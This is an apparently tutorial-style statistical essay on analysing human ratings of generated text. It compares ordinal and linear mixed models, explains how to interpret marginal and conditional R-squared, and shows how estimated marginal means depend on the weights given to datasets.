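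Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) reach a similar result in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* through utility theory, which economists use to represent preferences as numbers. Averaging ratings treats each one as a measure of how much the rater values a text. They prove that averaging can reverse a rater's true preference between two systems, even if the rater sees the steps between categories as equal, because every text within a category gets the same number.

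For example, suppose a rater values texts from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole number. System X always produces texts worth 3.0, which get a 3. Half of system Y's texts are worth 2.1 and also get a 3, while the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. Y's average rating is 3.5 and X's is 3.0, but Y's texts are worth only 2.6 on average. A CLMM would also rank Y first, because it is fitted to the same 3s and 4s. This kind of reversal can happen only when the true difference is less than one point, and many published improvements are that small.

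Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, with examples of the best and worst possible output where available. For open-ended tasks, they favor showing people several outputs from each of two systems, then asking how likely they are to prefer one system to the other. In a test on stories written by people and by GPT-3 models of different sizes, this method recovered all five expected preferences, while average ratings on a 5-point scale recovered two. Because the two methods also used different questions, the test can't show how much of the ratings' failure came from averaging.

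### What researchers do with ordinal data

In the three psychology journals that Liddell and Kruschke surveyed, every article that mentioned "Likert" and analysed ordinal data used a metric model. Syiem and Velloso found more variety in human-computer interaction. They randomly sampled papers from CHI 2024, the field's main conference, and reviewed the 94 that analysed ordinal data. Only eight analyses used a cumulative link mixed model (CLMM), and nine used a linear mixed model. Of the 527 hypothesis tests whose type they could identify, 319 assumed metric data.

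Nearly half of those 319 were non-parametric tests, which many researchers choose in order to avoid such assumptions. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with 61 uses, subtracts one rating from another and then ranks the differences. It ranks a change from 1 to 3 above a change from 4 to 5, which makes sense only if the steps are comparable. The Friedman test avoids subtraction by ranking each person's ratings separately, but researchers often followed it with signed-rank tests on the same data. Neither test would solve the problem of a few raters' tastes in a study of generated text, because neither has separate terms for raters and items.

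Syiem and Velloso's reanalysis of a virtual-reality experiment is weaker evidence for switching to ordinal models. The original analysis of variance found no effect of the training method on any of nine workload ratings, while the reanalysis found two significant differences, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.037. But its nine models each compared three training methods with a fourth, making 27 comparisons in total. One or two of these should fall below 0.05 by chance, and the reanalysis did not correct the p-values for this.

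### How much power the ordinal model gains

Howcroft and Rieser provide the main evidence on generated text. They fitted ordered-probit models to several sets of ratings, used the results to simulate new studies, and analysed each simulated study with both a linear and an ordinal mixed model. The ordinal model had more power in every setting, especially when raters and items varied a lot and the true difference was small. With 50 items, it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100.

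That would halve the cost of many studies, but the comparison favoured the ordinal model. The simulated ratings came from an ordered-probit model, so the ordinal model's assumptions were certain to hold. Howcroft and Rieser ran 100 simulated experiments per setting, so an estimated power of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. They also simulated only true differences, so the results do not show either model's false positive rate.

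The two models also calculated p-values differently. The linear model used approximate degrees of freedom, while the *ordinal* package uses z-values, with a cut-off of 1.96 however few raters there are. Each simulated rater judged 25 texts, so a study with 50 items per system and three ratings per text had only about 12 raters. With 11 degrees of freedom, the cut-off would be 2.20. Part of the ordinal model's advantage may therefore come from a more lenient test.

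The coarseness of the scale is unlikely to explain a twofold difference. In a large-sample calculation for independent ratings with the thresholds in the example above, a linear comparison of two systems needs only about 1% more ratings than an ordinal one for the same power, even for the news articles, where most ratings are 5s. Uneven thresholds or large differences between raters would require more extra ratings, but probably not double the number needed in most studies. The blog post *Simulation shows gain of clmm over ANOVA is small* reports minimal gain from the ordinal model in a modest simulation of assessors using a nine-point scale.

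### The case for the linear model

A linear model gives its results in points on the scale that raters used, so readers can understand "A scored 0.3 points higher than B" without explanation. A CLMM result such as "A's latent mean was 0.5 standard deviations higher" takes several sentences to explain. The linear model is also easier to fit. Fitting a CLMM requires averaging over every value that the random effects might take. There is no exact formula for this average, so the software approximates it, which becomes slow and unstable as random slopes are added. Syiem and Velloso warn that CLMMs can also fail to converge when there are many categories, as on a slider from 0 to 100.

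For small panels, a more important problem is that `clmm` has no small-sample correction. It estimates variances by ordinary maximum likelihood instead of REML, and it doesn't account for the few degrees of freedom that a small panel provides. Switching from a linear model with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom to a CLMM could turn a non-significant result into a significant one for that reason alone.

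In simulations since the 1930s, t-tests and similar methods have kept roughly the right false-positive rate when data are not normal. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* reports the same for rating scales, with a modest loss of power compared with continuous measurements, and suggests samples about 25% larger to compensate. Bross cites work by Kizach and others in support of linear mixed models for sentence ratings, and suggests the ordinal version for more conservative readers. These findings mostly concern false positives when two conditions are identical, and they don't address systems with equal latent means but different spreads, where Liddell and Kruschke found problems.

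Robitzsch (2020), in *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables*, argues that simulations cannot settle the dispute because their results depend on how the data are generated. The ordinal model performs better on data generated from a latent normal distribution, but a researcher can make the linear model perform better by generating data from a linear model. Applied researchers seldom test the assumption that latent scores are normally distributed. An ordinal model estimates the distances between categories from how often people used them, and Robitzsch considers those distances as implausible as equal ones.

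Robitzsch was writing about factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits in many questionnaire items, and not about comparisons between systems. Robitzsch's point about simulations still applies directly to Howcroft and Rieser's study. The conclusion that both treatments are equally defensible for items with three to six categories applies less well to ratings near a ceiling, because there the linear model, unlike an ordinal model, can predict an average above 5. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) takes the more practical view that researchers should check the assumptions an analysis makes instead of asking whether the data's level of measurement permits it.

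### Both models on the same ratings

*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) fitted both models to 4,832 ratings of live television captions. The 216 viewers, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, rated caption quality and their own understanding on 7-point scales. The captions came from the original broadcast or speech recognition software, and appeared with or without a delay. Broadcast captions typically lagged by 7 to 12 seconds, and software captions by about two.

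Delay lowered the average quality rating from 5.09 to 3.66 for broadcast captions and from 5.20 to 4.81 for speech recognition. Both models found this interaction, along with nearly everything else:

| Rating and effect | Linear F | Ordinal F | Same conclusion at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: source | 281.3 | 230.5 | Yes |
| Quality: delay | 623.8 | 547.1 | Yes |
| Quality: source × delay | 199.5 | 173.7 | Yes |
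| Understanding: source × delay | 107.2 | 87.7 | Yes |
| Quality: source × delay × hearing status | 4.8 (p = 0.056) | 6.1 (p = 0.018) | No |

The exception tests whether the interaction between source and delay differed among deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing viewers. The evidence changed only moderately, but the p-value crossed the conventional threshold, and it is not known which of the two p-values is more accurate. A change in a high-order interaction is unsurprising, because interactions depend most on the distances assumed between ratings.

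In the other four rows, the ordinal model's F is smaller, so these data show no general gain in sensitivity from using it. Ceiling effects were moderate for quality, with no more than 21% of ratings in any condition at either end of the scale. For understanding, up to 37% of ratings were at the top, but the two models still led to the same conclusions.

Both models had random intercepts for viewers and videos but no random slopes, although some viewers probably mind delay more than others. Leaving out that variation makes the standard errors for the effect of delay too small in both models, so the results may be unreliable even though the models agree.

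A linear model is usually adequate when a study asks which of two systems scores higher on average and most ratings are away from the ends of the scale. An ordinal model is worth the extra effort when many ratings are at the top or bottom, when the systems' ratings differ in spread, or when the main claim is that a gap between systems varies across datasets of different difficulty. Fitting both models is better still, as long as the researchers report both results regardless of which they prefer.

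### Proportional odds and unequal spread

A standard CLMM makes the strong assumption that changing the system shifts every threshold by the same amount. With a logit link, this means the odds of scoring above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4 all change by the same factor, so statisticians call it the *proportional odds* assumption. It fails if, for example, a new system eliminates the worst outputs without increasing the number of excellent ones.

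In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) use invented data to illustrate the problem. In their example, 100 Marines and 100 college students rate how often they feel sad, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). In the first scenario, 30% of Marines and 20% of students answer "never", and the cumulative percentage is also higher for Marines at every later cut between categories. Converting the percentages to thresholds gives gaps between the groups of 0.32, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.44, which are close enough for a single shift to describe them.

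In the second scenario, 40% of Marines are never sad and 30% are always sad, while most students choose the categories in between. The gaps are now 1.39, 1.08, 0.61 and −0.32. The students' average is higher, at 3.62 against 2.75, but more Marines than students give the highest answer. No single number from a t-test, a rank test or a standard CLMM can describe this difference. The same pattern could appear when comparing a language model that is usually either excellent or useless with one that is consistently mediocre.

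An analyst can make the same check by calculating the cumulative percentages for each system and converting them to thresholds. Formal tests, such as the Brant test for models without random effects, will detect departures too small to matter when there are thousands of ratings. If the gaps clearly differ, the analyst can let the thresholds or the latent standard deviation vary by system. The *ordinal* package has the options `nominal` and `scale` for these, though not all of its functions accept them alongside random effects. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) describes more flexible Bayesian models.

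### Raters with their own thresholds

The rater intercept in a CLMM moves all of a person's thresholds up or down together, so it can represent strictness but not a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose one rater has the four thresholds of the earlier example, and another gives only 3s and 4s, with a single threshold at 0. Raising a system's latent mean from 0 to 0.5 raises its average rating from the first rater by 0.48 points and from the second by 0.19.

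Both raters see the same improvement, but the first has two and a half times as much influence on the average gap. In a mixed-effects model with random slopes, this difference in scale use looks like a difference in taste. It gives more weight to the preferences of people who use the whole scale, although in a fully crossed design it doesn't favour either system by itself.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that giving raters the same scale doesn't make their numbers comparable, and that standardizing each rater's scores doesn't reliably fix this. They argue that averaging across raters is justified only if raters agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same scores. Including examples of both in the instructions can help with translation, where a correct answer exists, but helps less with stories. A model can also estimate separate thresholds for each rater, but this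 takes many ratings per person in every category, and a rater who never uses 1 or 5 provides no information about where their thresholds for those scores would be.

### Reporting the result as probabilities

The coefficients of a logit CLMM describe changes in odds, which are easy to misread as changes in probability. In the virtual-reality experiment, Syiem and Velloso's model gave a coefficient of −1.195 for the physical demand reported by one group relative to another. Raising *e* to that power gives an odds ratio of 0.303, so the odds of a higher rating were about 70% lower. Syiem and Velloso describe higher ratings as about 70% less likely, but the fall in probability depends on how common those ratings are in the comparison group. If half of that group gave more than a certain rating, the model would predict 23% in the other group, a fall of just over half. If 90% did, it would predict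 73%, a fall of less than a fifth.

Predicted probabilities for each category avoid this confusion. For the news articles in the earlier example, a paper could report that A's summaries get a 5 in 69% of cases and B's in 50%, with a confidence interval for the 19-percentage-point difference. It could add the predicted average ratings, 4.62 and 4.32, for comparison with the linear model's averages. A second table or a bar chart of the raw percentages would show whether the model fits.

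The paper should also specify whose ratings the probabilities describe. Setting the random effects to zero gives the prediction for a typical rater and item, which generally differs from the average over all raters. If raters' strictness has a latent standard deviation of 1, a typical rater gives a 5 to about 7% of B's meeting summaries, but the average across raters is 14%. The average is higher because strict raters can fall at most 7 percentage points below the typical rater, while generous raters can exceed it by much more. The average across raters is the figure to compare with the observed percentages.

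## What marginal and conditional R-squared say about a model

Papers that fit a mixed-effects model often summarize it with one or two values of R-squared (R²). In an ordinary regression, R² is the share of the variance in the outcome that the predictors account for, from 0 to 1. A mixed-effects model also has random effects, and it is not obvious whether their variance should count as explained. Some older definitions could give a negative R², or one that fell when the researcher added a predictor. In *A general and simple method for obtaining R2*, Nakagawa and Schielzeth (2013) recommended reporting two values. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* describes their method as the one with the most support.

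*Marginal R²* counts only the fixed effects as explained, while *conditional R²* counts the random effects too:

marginal R² = σ²(fixed) / [ σ²(fixed) + σ²(random) + σ²(residual) ]

conditional R² = [ σ²(fixed) + σ²(random) ] / [ σ²(fixed) + σ²(random) + σ²(residual) ]

To find σ²(fixed), the software predicts every rating in the table from the fixed effects alone and takes the variance of those predictions. If all the random effects are intercepts, σ²(random) is the sum of their variances.

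Suppose a model of 1-to-5 ratings, with systems as the only fixed effect, gives these variances:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Systems (fixed) | 0.02 |
| Raters (random) | 0.45 |
| Items (random) | 0.15 |
| Residual | 0.38 |
| Total | 1.00 |

The marginal R² is 0.02 and the conditional R² is 0.02 + 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.62. Nearly three quarters of the 0.62 comes from differences in how strict the raters are. If the systems were equal and nothing else changed, the conditional R² would still be 0.60/0.98, or 0.61, so it is almost no help in judging whether the systems differ.

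### A small marginal value can hide a useful difference

With two systems and equal numbers of ratings, σ²(fixed) is a quarter of the squared gap between their means. A value of 0.02 therefore means a gap of 0.28 points, about the size that many published comparisons are designed to detect. If raters could give scores between the whole numbers, a rater who judged both systems on the same item would score the better one higher about 63% of the time. The marginal R² is small because its denominator is the total variance of single ratings, which includes differences in rater strictness that don't matter when choosing between the systems.

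The value also depends on which systems the study includes. Suppose three systems have means of 3.3, 3.5 and 3.7, and all other variance adds up to 0.98. The variance of the means is 0.027, so the marginal R² is 0.027/1.007, or about 0.03. Now the researchers add a poor baseline with a mean of 1.5:

| Systems in the study | Variance of the means | Marginal R² |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3, 3.5, 3.7 | 0.027 | 0.03 |
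| 3.3, 3.5, 3.7, 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| The same four, with the baseline in only 10% of rows | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The first three systems differ no more than before, so a reader choosing among them has learned nothing new. The number of ratings the baseline receives also changes the marginal R², because σ²(fixed) is a variance over rows. A paper can therefore report a large marginal R² even when the leading systems are nearly indistinguishable.

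### A large conditional value is not agreement

Conditional R² includes the variance explained by random effects, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the predictors have strong effects. Yet *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of artificial languages that people and language models develop while communicating, takes higher conditional values to mean that "correlations are stronger". Its models predict success in communication from a property of the language, with a random intercept for each round. If some rounds went better than others, these intercepts could make the conditional R² high even if the property had no effect.

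For ratings, the same mistake can make disagreement between raters look like success. In the example with a conditional R² of 0.62, two raters who score the same text share only the effects of the system and the item, which make up 17% of the variance, so their scores would have an intraclass correlation of just 0.17. If training cut the variance between raters from 0.45 to 0.05, that correlation would rise to 0.28, but the conditional R² would fall to 0.37.

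The Bangla emoji ratings show that conditional R² can be high even when raters barely agree. The figures Sadab and Sakhawat published imply a conditional R² of about 0.68 for a model with random intercepts for raters, sentences and each pairing of rater, sentence and system. Yet Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014, almost exactly chance level, and the intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.116. Differences in raters' strictness accounted for 29% of the random variance, and their reactions to particular sentences for another 23%.

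Kishore reports human ratings with a similar conditional R² but the opposite meaning. The variance was 0.871 for the rated emails, 0.145 for raters and 0.391 for the residual, so a model with no fixed effects would have a conditional R² of 0.72. Most of this comes from differences between the emails. A single rater's scores distinguished the emails with a reliability of 0.69, so these raters largely agreed.

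### Nor is it proof of a good model

A high R² does not show that a model is correct, and a model with a low one can still be informative, as Rights and Sterba (2019), in *Quantifying Explained Variance in Multilevel Models*, point out. The Bangla data make this concrete. The table shows what three models of the same 6,960 ratings would give, calculated from the published mean squares and variance shares:

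| Random intercepts in the model | Marginal R² | Conditional R² | Test of the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater, sentence | 0.006 | 0.45 | p below 0.001 |
| Also rater × sentence and system × sentence | 0.006 | 0.64 | p below 0.001 |
| Also system × rater | 0.006 | 0.68 | p about 0.8 |

The system-by-rater term in the last row adds only 0.04 to the conditional R², but it reverses the conclusion about the systems. The second model's R² of 0.64 would give an analyst no reason to suspect that the model left out the most important source of error.

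The marginal value of 0.006 is not evidence of a real difference either. The formula uses the estimated means without correcting for their uncertainty, so chance differences between systems count as explained variance. If all eight systems were equally good, and three people rated them whose tastes varied as much as these raters' did, the marginal R² would average about 0.010.

In *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017) warn against using R² to judge a model's quality. They recommend considering it alongside information criteria, which weigh fit against complexity, and checks of the model's assumptions and sensitivity to outliers.

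### Random slopes

The original formula assumed that every rating has the same random-effect variance. This is false in a model with random slopes. Johnson (2014), in *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models*, solved the problem by calculating the variance separately for each row and averaging the results. For a row where the system has the code *x*, the raters contribute:

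σ²(intercept) + 2*x* × covariance(intercept, slope) + *x*² × σ²(slope)

Suppose the two systems are coded −0.5 and 0.5, the intercept variance is 0.45, the slope variance is 0.16 and the two effects are uncorrelated. Each row then has a rater variance of 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.49. Simply adding the two variances would give 0.61. If the analyst had coded the systems 0 and 1, the sum would be 0.65, but Johnson's average would still be 0.49. The R packages MuMIn and performance compute this average automatically. The compact model with `(1 | rater:system)` doesn't need this adjustment because all its random effects are intercepts.

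Before this extension, Nakagawa and Schielzeth had suggested fitting a second model without random slopes to calculate R². Johnson expects that shortcut to give nearly the same marginal value when the data are balanced. It can fail when one person gives many more ratings than the others, because a model without random slopes lets that person's preferences skew the estimated difference between the systems. The conditional value will usually be too low if the slopes matter, because their variance is included in the residual.

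Rights and Sterba go further and report the slopes separately. They divide the total variance into five parts, which in a study of generated text, with raters as the clusters, would be:

| Source of variance | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed effects of predictors that vary within a rater | Average differences between systems |
| Fixed effects of predictors that vary between raters | Experts scoring lower than crowdworkers |
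| Random slopes | Raters' different tastes in systems |
| Random intercepts | Raters' different strictness |
| Residual | Everything else |

They build 12 measures from these, some of which use only part of the variance as the denominator. In the first example, leaving out the variance between raters would raise the systems' share from 0.02 to 0.02/0.55, or 0.036.

In simulated data, a conditional R² of 0.80 can come entirely from a predictor's average effect, entirely from its random slopes or entirely from random intercepts. In the second case, the predictor matters within each cluster but has no effect on average. A reanalysis of mathematics scores from 519 students in 23 schools shows a milder version of this pattern. The marginal R² was 0.20 and the conditional R² was 0.56, with random slopes for homework time and parental education accounting for 0.24. Differences between schools in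 the effects of these two predictors thus explained more variance than all the fixed effects combined. In another dataset, of 2,287 students, the slopes varied significantly but accounted for only 0.01 of the variance.

For comparing systems, the most useful numbers in this partition are the shares of variance due to average differences between systems and to slopes, which capture how raters differ in their preferences among systems. In the Bangla study, average differences accounted for 0.6% of the variance and slopes for 3.4%. Both shares are small compared with the conditional R² of 0.68, but the share for slopes is more than five times the share for average differences.

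The framework applies to ratings grouped by one factor, such as raters, but most tables of ratings also have items crossed with raters. Luo and Kwok (2010) took an older measure, based on how much the predictors reduce prediction error, and extended it to models with crossed random intercepts. With the compact model, dividing each variance by the total gives a similar partition.

### Dataset effects and part R-squared

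Marginal R² covers all the fixed effects together, so it describes the systems only if they are the only fixed effect. Suppose the study in the first example covers news articles and meeting transcripts in equal numbers, and news summaries score a full point higher. That difference has a variance of 0.25. In a model without a term for dataset, it becomes part of the item variance. Adding the term moves it into the fixed effects:

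| Fixed effects | Marginal R² | Conditional R² |
|---|---|---|
| System | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| System and dataset | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The marginal R² is more than ten times larger, although the systems differ exactly as much as before. A reader who took 0.22 as the effect of the systems would mistake the ease of summarizing news for a difference in quality between them.

The same caution applies to the marginal R² of 0.080 in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), where the conditional R² is 0.326. Laypeople, experts and two chatbots rated scientific claims on 5-point scales. The fixed effects included the wording of the claim, the group of raters, whether a rater was a native English speaker and the scientific field, so the 0.080 covers more than the effect of wording. It also depends partly on the decision to include chatbots, which gave higher ratings than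 most people did.

*Part R²* isolates the contribution of one predictor. Stoffel, Nakagawa and Schielzeth (2021), in *partR2*, describe an R package that fits the model again without that predictor, keeps the same random effects and calculates:

part R² = [ σ²(fixed, full model) − σ²(fixed, reduced model) ] / total variance

In the example, the full model has a fixed-effect variance of 0.27, the model without systems has 0.25, and the total variance is 1.25. The part R² for systems is therefore 0.02/1.25 = 0.016. *Partial R²* also subtracts the reduced model's fixed-effect variance from the denominator, which gives 0.02/1.00 = 0.020. Stoffel and colleagues prefer part R² because its denominator is the total variance, whereas that of partial R² changes with the other predictors. For comparing systems, though, partial R² has the advantage that adding an easier dataset does not make the systems'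 contribution look smaller.

If a disproportionately large share of the news ratings are for system A, system and dataset overlap as predictors. Part R² for system then includes only the variance that dataset cannot explain. The package also calculates an *inclusive R²*, which adds the variance that both can explain.

In a model with the interaction `system * dataset`, removing `system` but keeping `system:dataset` gives a part R² of zero for systems. The reduced model makes the same predictions as the full one, because R rewrites the interaction to estimate a separate gap between systems for each dataset. Removing both terms gives the variance explained by all the terms that involve systems. To separate the average gap from the interaction, the analyst has to convert the categories into centred numerical variables first.

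### R-squared on a latent scale

In a linear model, the residual variance is estimated from the data, in squared rating points. A model of yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a summary is acceptable, has no residual of this kind. One solution is to use the variance of the latent noise instead, which is fixed by the link function rather than estimated from the data. It is 1 for a probit model and π²/3, or about 3.29, for a logit model.

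Nakagawa and colleagues extended R² to several other kinds of data, including skewed measurements such as response times. They also described an alternative for yes-or-no data that approximates the variance of single judgements on their original scale. For a logit model, this variance is 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the proportion of yes answers. It is at least 4, so R² is always lower than with 3.29. If 90% of summaries are acceptable, the variance is 11.1. With a fixed-effect variance of 0.2 and a random-effect variance of 1.5, the conditional R² would then be 0.13, compared with 0.34 using 3.29, so a paper should state which method it used.

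Their paper does not discuss cumulative link models for ordered ratings, but these models assume the same latent distributions, so analysts can use 1 or 3.29 in the same way. The resulting R² is the share of variance in the latent scores, not in the ratings. In the earlier example of a ceiling effect, system A was half a latent unit better than B on both news and meetings, which gives a marginal R² of 0.059 for each dataset. Linear models of the ratings would give about 0.054 for meetings and 0.042 for news.

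### Comparing studies and reporting the components

R² values from different studies are comparable only if the designs are similar. Stretching a 5-point scale to run from 0 to 100 leaves R² unchanged, but giving raters seven labels instead of five may change how they use the scale, and therefore the variances. Averaging the ratings has a larger effect. Suppose that in the first example the same three people rate every text, and the researchers analyse each text's average rating. Differences in strictness between raters then add no variance between texts, and the residual variance falls from 0.38 to 0.38/3. The marginal R² rises from 0.02 to 0.02/0.297, or about 0.07, although the systems and the individual ratings are the same.

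Marginal R² also depends on which effects are treated as fixed and which as random. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) treats brand, language, model provider and prompt as random effects in its main model, so the marginal R² is zero by definition, however much the providers differ. The paper instead reports each variance as a share of the total. It also cautions that the residual contains interactions and should not be read as the variation between repeated runs.

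R² also has a margin of error, which papers seldom report. With three raters, a 95% interval for the rater variance of 0.45 would run from about 0.12 to 18. Even if the other variances were known exactly, the conditional R² could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.98. The partR2 package calculates intervals for marginal and part R² by simulating data from the fitted model and refitting the model to the simulated data, usually about 1,000 times.

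Reporting the variance components with the two values prevents most of these misreadings. In R, `VarCorr(model)` lists the random-effect and residual variances. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), a study of how language models rate repeated statements, reports some of this information by giving intraclass correlations for statements and simulations as well as both kinds of R². For the first example, a paper could report that systems accounted for 2% of the variance, raters for 45%, items for 15% and the residual for 38%, with a marginal R² of 0.02 and a conditional R² of 0.62. It should also give the difference between the systems in rating points, with a confidence interval.

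## Estimated marginal means: comparing systems across unequal datasets

The difference between two systems in rating points can even have the wrong sign if their ratings come from different mixes of datasets. Suppose system A has 80 ratings on easy items and 20 on hard ones, while system B has 20 and 80:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 4.2 (80 ratings) | 4.4 (20 ratings) |
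| Hard items | 3.0 (20 ratings) | 3.2 (80 ratings) |
| Average of all ratings | 3.96 | 3.44 |
| Average of the two datasets | 3.6 | 3.8 |

B scores 0.2 points higher on both datasets, but A's average over all its ratings is half a point higher because most of A's ratings are for easy items. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The last row removes it by giving each dataset the same weight, and its figures are *estimated marginal means* (EMMs). An EMM is the model's predicted mean for a system, averaged over the other factors with stated weights.

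Yates proposed this kind of average in 1934 for tables with unequal numbers of observations in their cells (Therneau, 2024, *Population contrasts*). The statistics program SAS calls these averages least-squares means, a name that many papers still use. Lenth and Piaskowski, who wrote the R package emmeans, credit Searle, Speed and Milliken (1980) with suggesting the current term, estimated marginal means (EMMs). Searle and colleagues called the true value a population marginal mean, and the EMM estimates it from a fitted model.

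### Predictions on a reference grid

The emmeans package first lists every combination of the levels of the fixed effects, called the *reference grid*. Two systems and two datasets make a grid of four rows. The package then predicts a rating for each row and averages the predictions for each system, with equal weights unless the analyst chooses others.

For the table above, a model without an interaction would have an intercept of 4.2 (A on easy items), a coefficient of 0.2 for system B and one of −1.2 for hard items. A's EMM is 4.2 + ½ × (−1.2) = 3.6, and B's is 4.2 + 0.2 + ½ × (−1.2) = 3.8. Each EMM is therefore a weighted sum of the model's coefficients. If the row vector *c* holds the weights, here (1, 0, ½) for A, and *V* is the matrix of the coefficients' variances and covariances, then:

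variance of the EMM = *c* *V* *c*′

The standard error is the square root of this. The random effects enter through *V*, so a model that leaves out raters' tastes also gives standard errors that are too small for the EMMs. emmeans' *Basics of estimated marginal means* stresses that the results summarize the model, not the data, so the means are unreliable if the model is bad.

The same guide includes a real case of Simpson's paradox, from an experiment on pigs' diets. The outcome was the reciprocal of the concentration of leucine, an amino acid. Its raw average was slightly higher for pigs on 18% protein than for those on 15%, although the model predicted a lower value at 18% for every source of protein. Three of the five pigs on 18% protein ate fish, which tended to produce higher values, compared with two of the seven on 15%.

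EMMs correct for an unequal mix, but the estimates are still less precise than they would be with a balanced design. If the ratings in the first example were independent and had a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the systems would have a standard error of 0.18, so B's lead of 0.2 would be far from significant. With 50 ratings in each cell, the standard error would be 0.14. The uneven design, with 100 ratings per system, is only as precise as a balanced one with 64.

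For models fitted with lme4, emmeans uses Kenward-Roger degrees of freedom by default and offers Satterthwaite as an option. If the data have more than 3,000 rows, however, by default it uses the normal distribution instead of either method and prints the degrees of freedom as `Inf`. This can make confidence intervals far too narrow when a small panel rates many texts. For example, two systems, three raters and 600 items make 3,600 rows, and the critical value would fall from about 4.30 to 1.96, making the interval less than half as wide as it should be. The analyst can raise the row limit with `pbkrtest.limit` for Kenward-Roger or `lmerTest.limit` for Satterthwaite.

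### When each system wins one dataset

In the first example, B leads by 0.2 whatever weights the analyst chooses, because the gap is the same on both datasets. In Therneau's example, a linear model of flaws in soldered circuit boards, changing the weights likewise changed every mean but not the differences between them. With an interaction, where the gap varies by dataset, the weights also affect the differences and can change which system scores higher.

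Suppose that A scores 4.5 on easy items and 2.9 on hard ones, while B scores 3.9 and 3.5. Each system wins one dataset by 0.6 points. If *w* is the share of easy items, A's lead is 0.6*w* − 0.6(1 − *w*) = 1.2*w* − 0.6. The table uses the same numbers of ratings as before:

| Weights | Easy share for A | Easy share for B | A's mean | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 3.70 | 3.70 |
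| Proportional | 50% | 50% | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Cells | 80% | 20% | 4.18 | 3.58 |
| Target population with mostly easy texts | 80% | 80% | 4.18 | 3.82 |
| Target population with mostly hard texts | 20% | 20% | 3.22 | 3.58 |

*Proportional* weights are based on each dataset's total number of ratings in the table and are the same for both systems. They match equal weights here only because each dataset has 100 ratings. *Cells* weights are based on how many ratings each system has in each dataset, so they reproduce the raw averages and the unfair comparison that EMMs are meant to prevent.

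emmeans' *Working with messy data* describes two more options. *Flat* weights are equal but skip combinations with no data. *Outer* weights matter when the average covers two factors, such as dataset and language. They multiply the share of each dataset by the share of each language, whereas proportional weights use the share of each combination. In that guide's example, a study of nutrition training for low-income mothers, the model predicts that white mothers' scores improved more than Black mothers' by 1.7 points with equal weights, 0.6 with proportional or outer weights, 0.9 with flat weights and 2.4 with cells weights.

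Target-population weights come from outside the study. If 80% of the texts that a company summarizes are easy, A is the better choice by 0.36 points, and an analyst can obtain that result with:

```r
library(emmeans)
emmeans(model, ~ system, weights = c(0.8, 0.2))  # easy, hard
```

### The weights are a claim about use

emmeans uses equal weights because they suit designed experiments. An agronomist who tests four fertilizers on plots in different parts of a field has no reason to count one part more than another. Therneau accepts this for experiments but thinks that researchers overuse equal weights elsewhere, where they are too often the "answer to a question that nobody asked". In a blood-test study of people aged 50 and over, giving each age group the same weight meant counting people over 90 as heavily as those in their fifties. The difference between men and women rose from 0.39 to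 0.59 units, in a population that no doctor will ever see.

Evaluations of generated text fall between these cases. Researchers choose the datasets, as in an experiment, but readers use the results to choose a system for their own texts. Using equal weights means assuming that those texts will be divided evenly among the datasets. The assumed mix also depends on how the researchers divide their material. With three news datasets and one of meeting transcripts, equal weights give news 75% of the total weight.

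Van der Lee, Castro Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Data-to-Text Generation Based on Small Datasets*, provide a real example. They tested programs that turn tables of data into sentences, and asked whether *pseudo-labelling*, which uses a model to create extra training examples from unlabelled texts, improved the output. Raters judged correctness on 7-point scales:

| Dataset | Raters | Without extra examples | With pseudo-labelling | Gain |
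|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACAPO (English) | 43 | 4.93 | 5.57 | 0.64 |
| CACAPO (Dutch) | 41 | 5.15 | 5.75 | 0.60 |
| WebNLG | 99 | 3.99 | 5.63 | 1.64 |
| E2E | 9 | 4.25 | 3.86 | −0.39 |

Van der Lee and colleagues report overall means of 4.46 and 5.56 beside their tests of EMMs, a gain of 1.10 points. These means match averages weighted by the number of raters, which give WebNLG more than half the weight. Weighting the four datasets equally would give a gain of only 0.62. But the study sampled its texts from 19 subject areas, ten of them in WebNLG and one in E2E, with about ten raters for each. Weighting each dataset by its number of subject areas also gives 1.10. "Equally weighted" can therefore describe either the 0.62 gain (across datasets) or the 1.10 gain (across subject areas), so a paper needs to state which it means.

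### When to report each dataset separately

No average can describe the second example well, because the choice between A and B depends on the texts. The same code with `~ system | dataset` gives the means within each dataset. These should be the main result if the better system changes from one dataset to another, or if the gap varies enough to affect someone's choice. Van der Lee and colleagues reported these means and found that E2E was the exception. The small fall on E2E was not significant, but only nine people rated that dataset. If readers still need one number, authors can add the share of easy texts at which the two systems break even, which is 50% in the second example.

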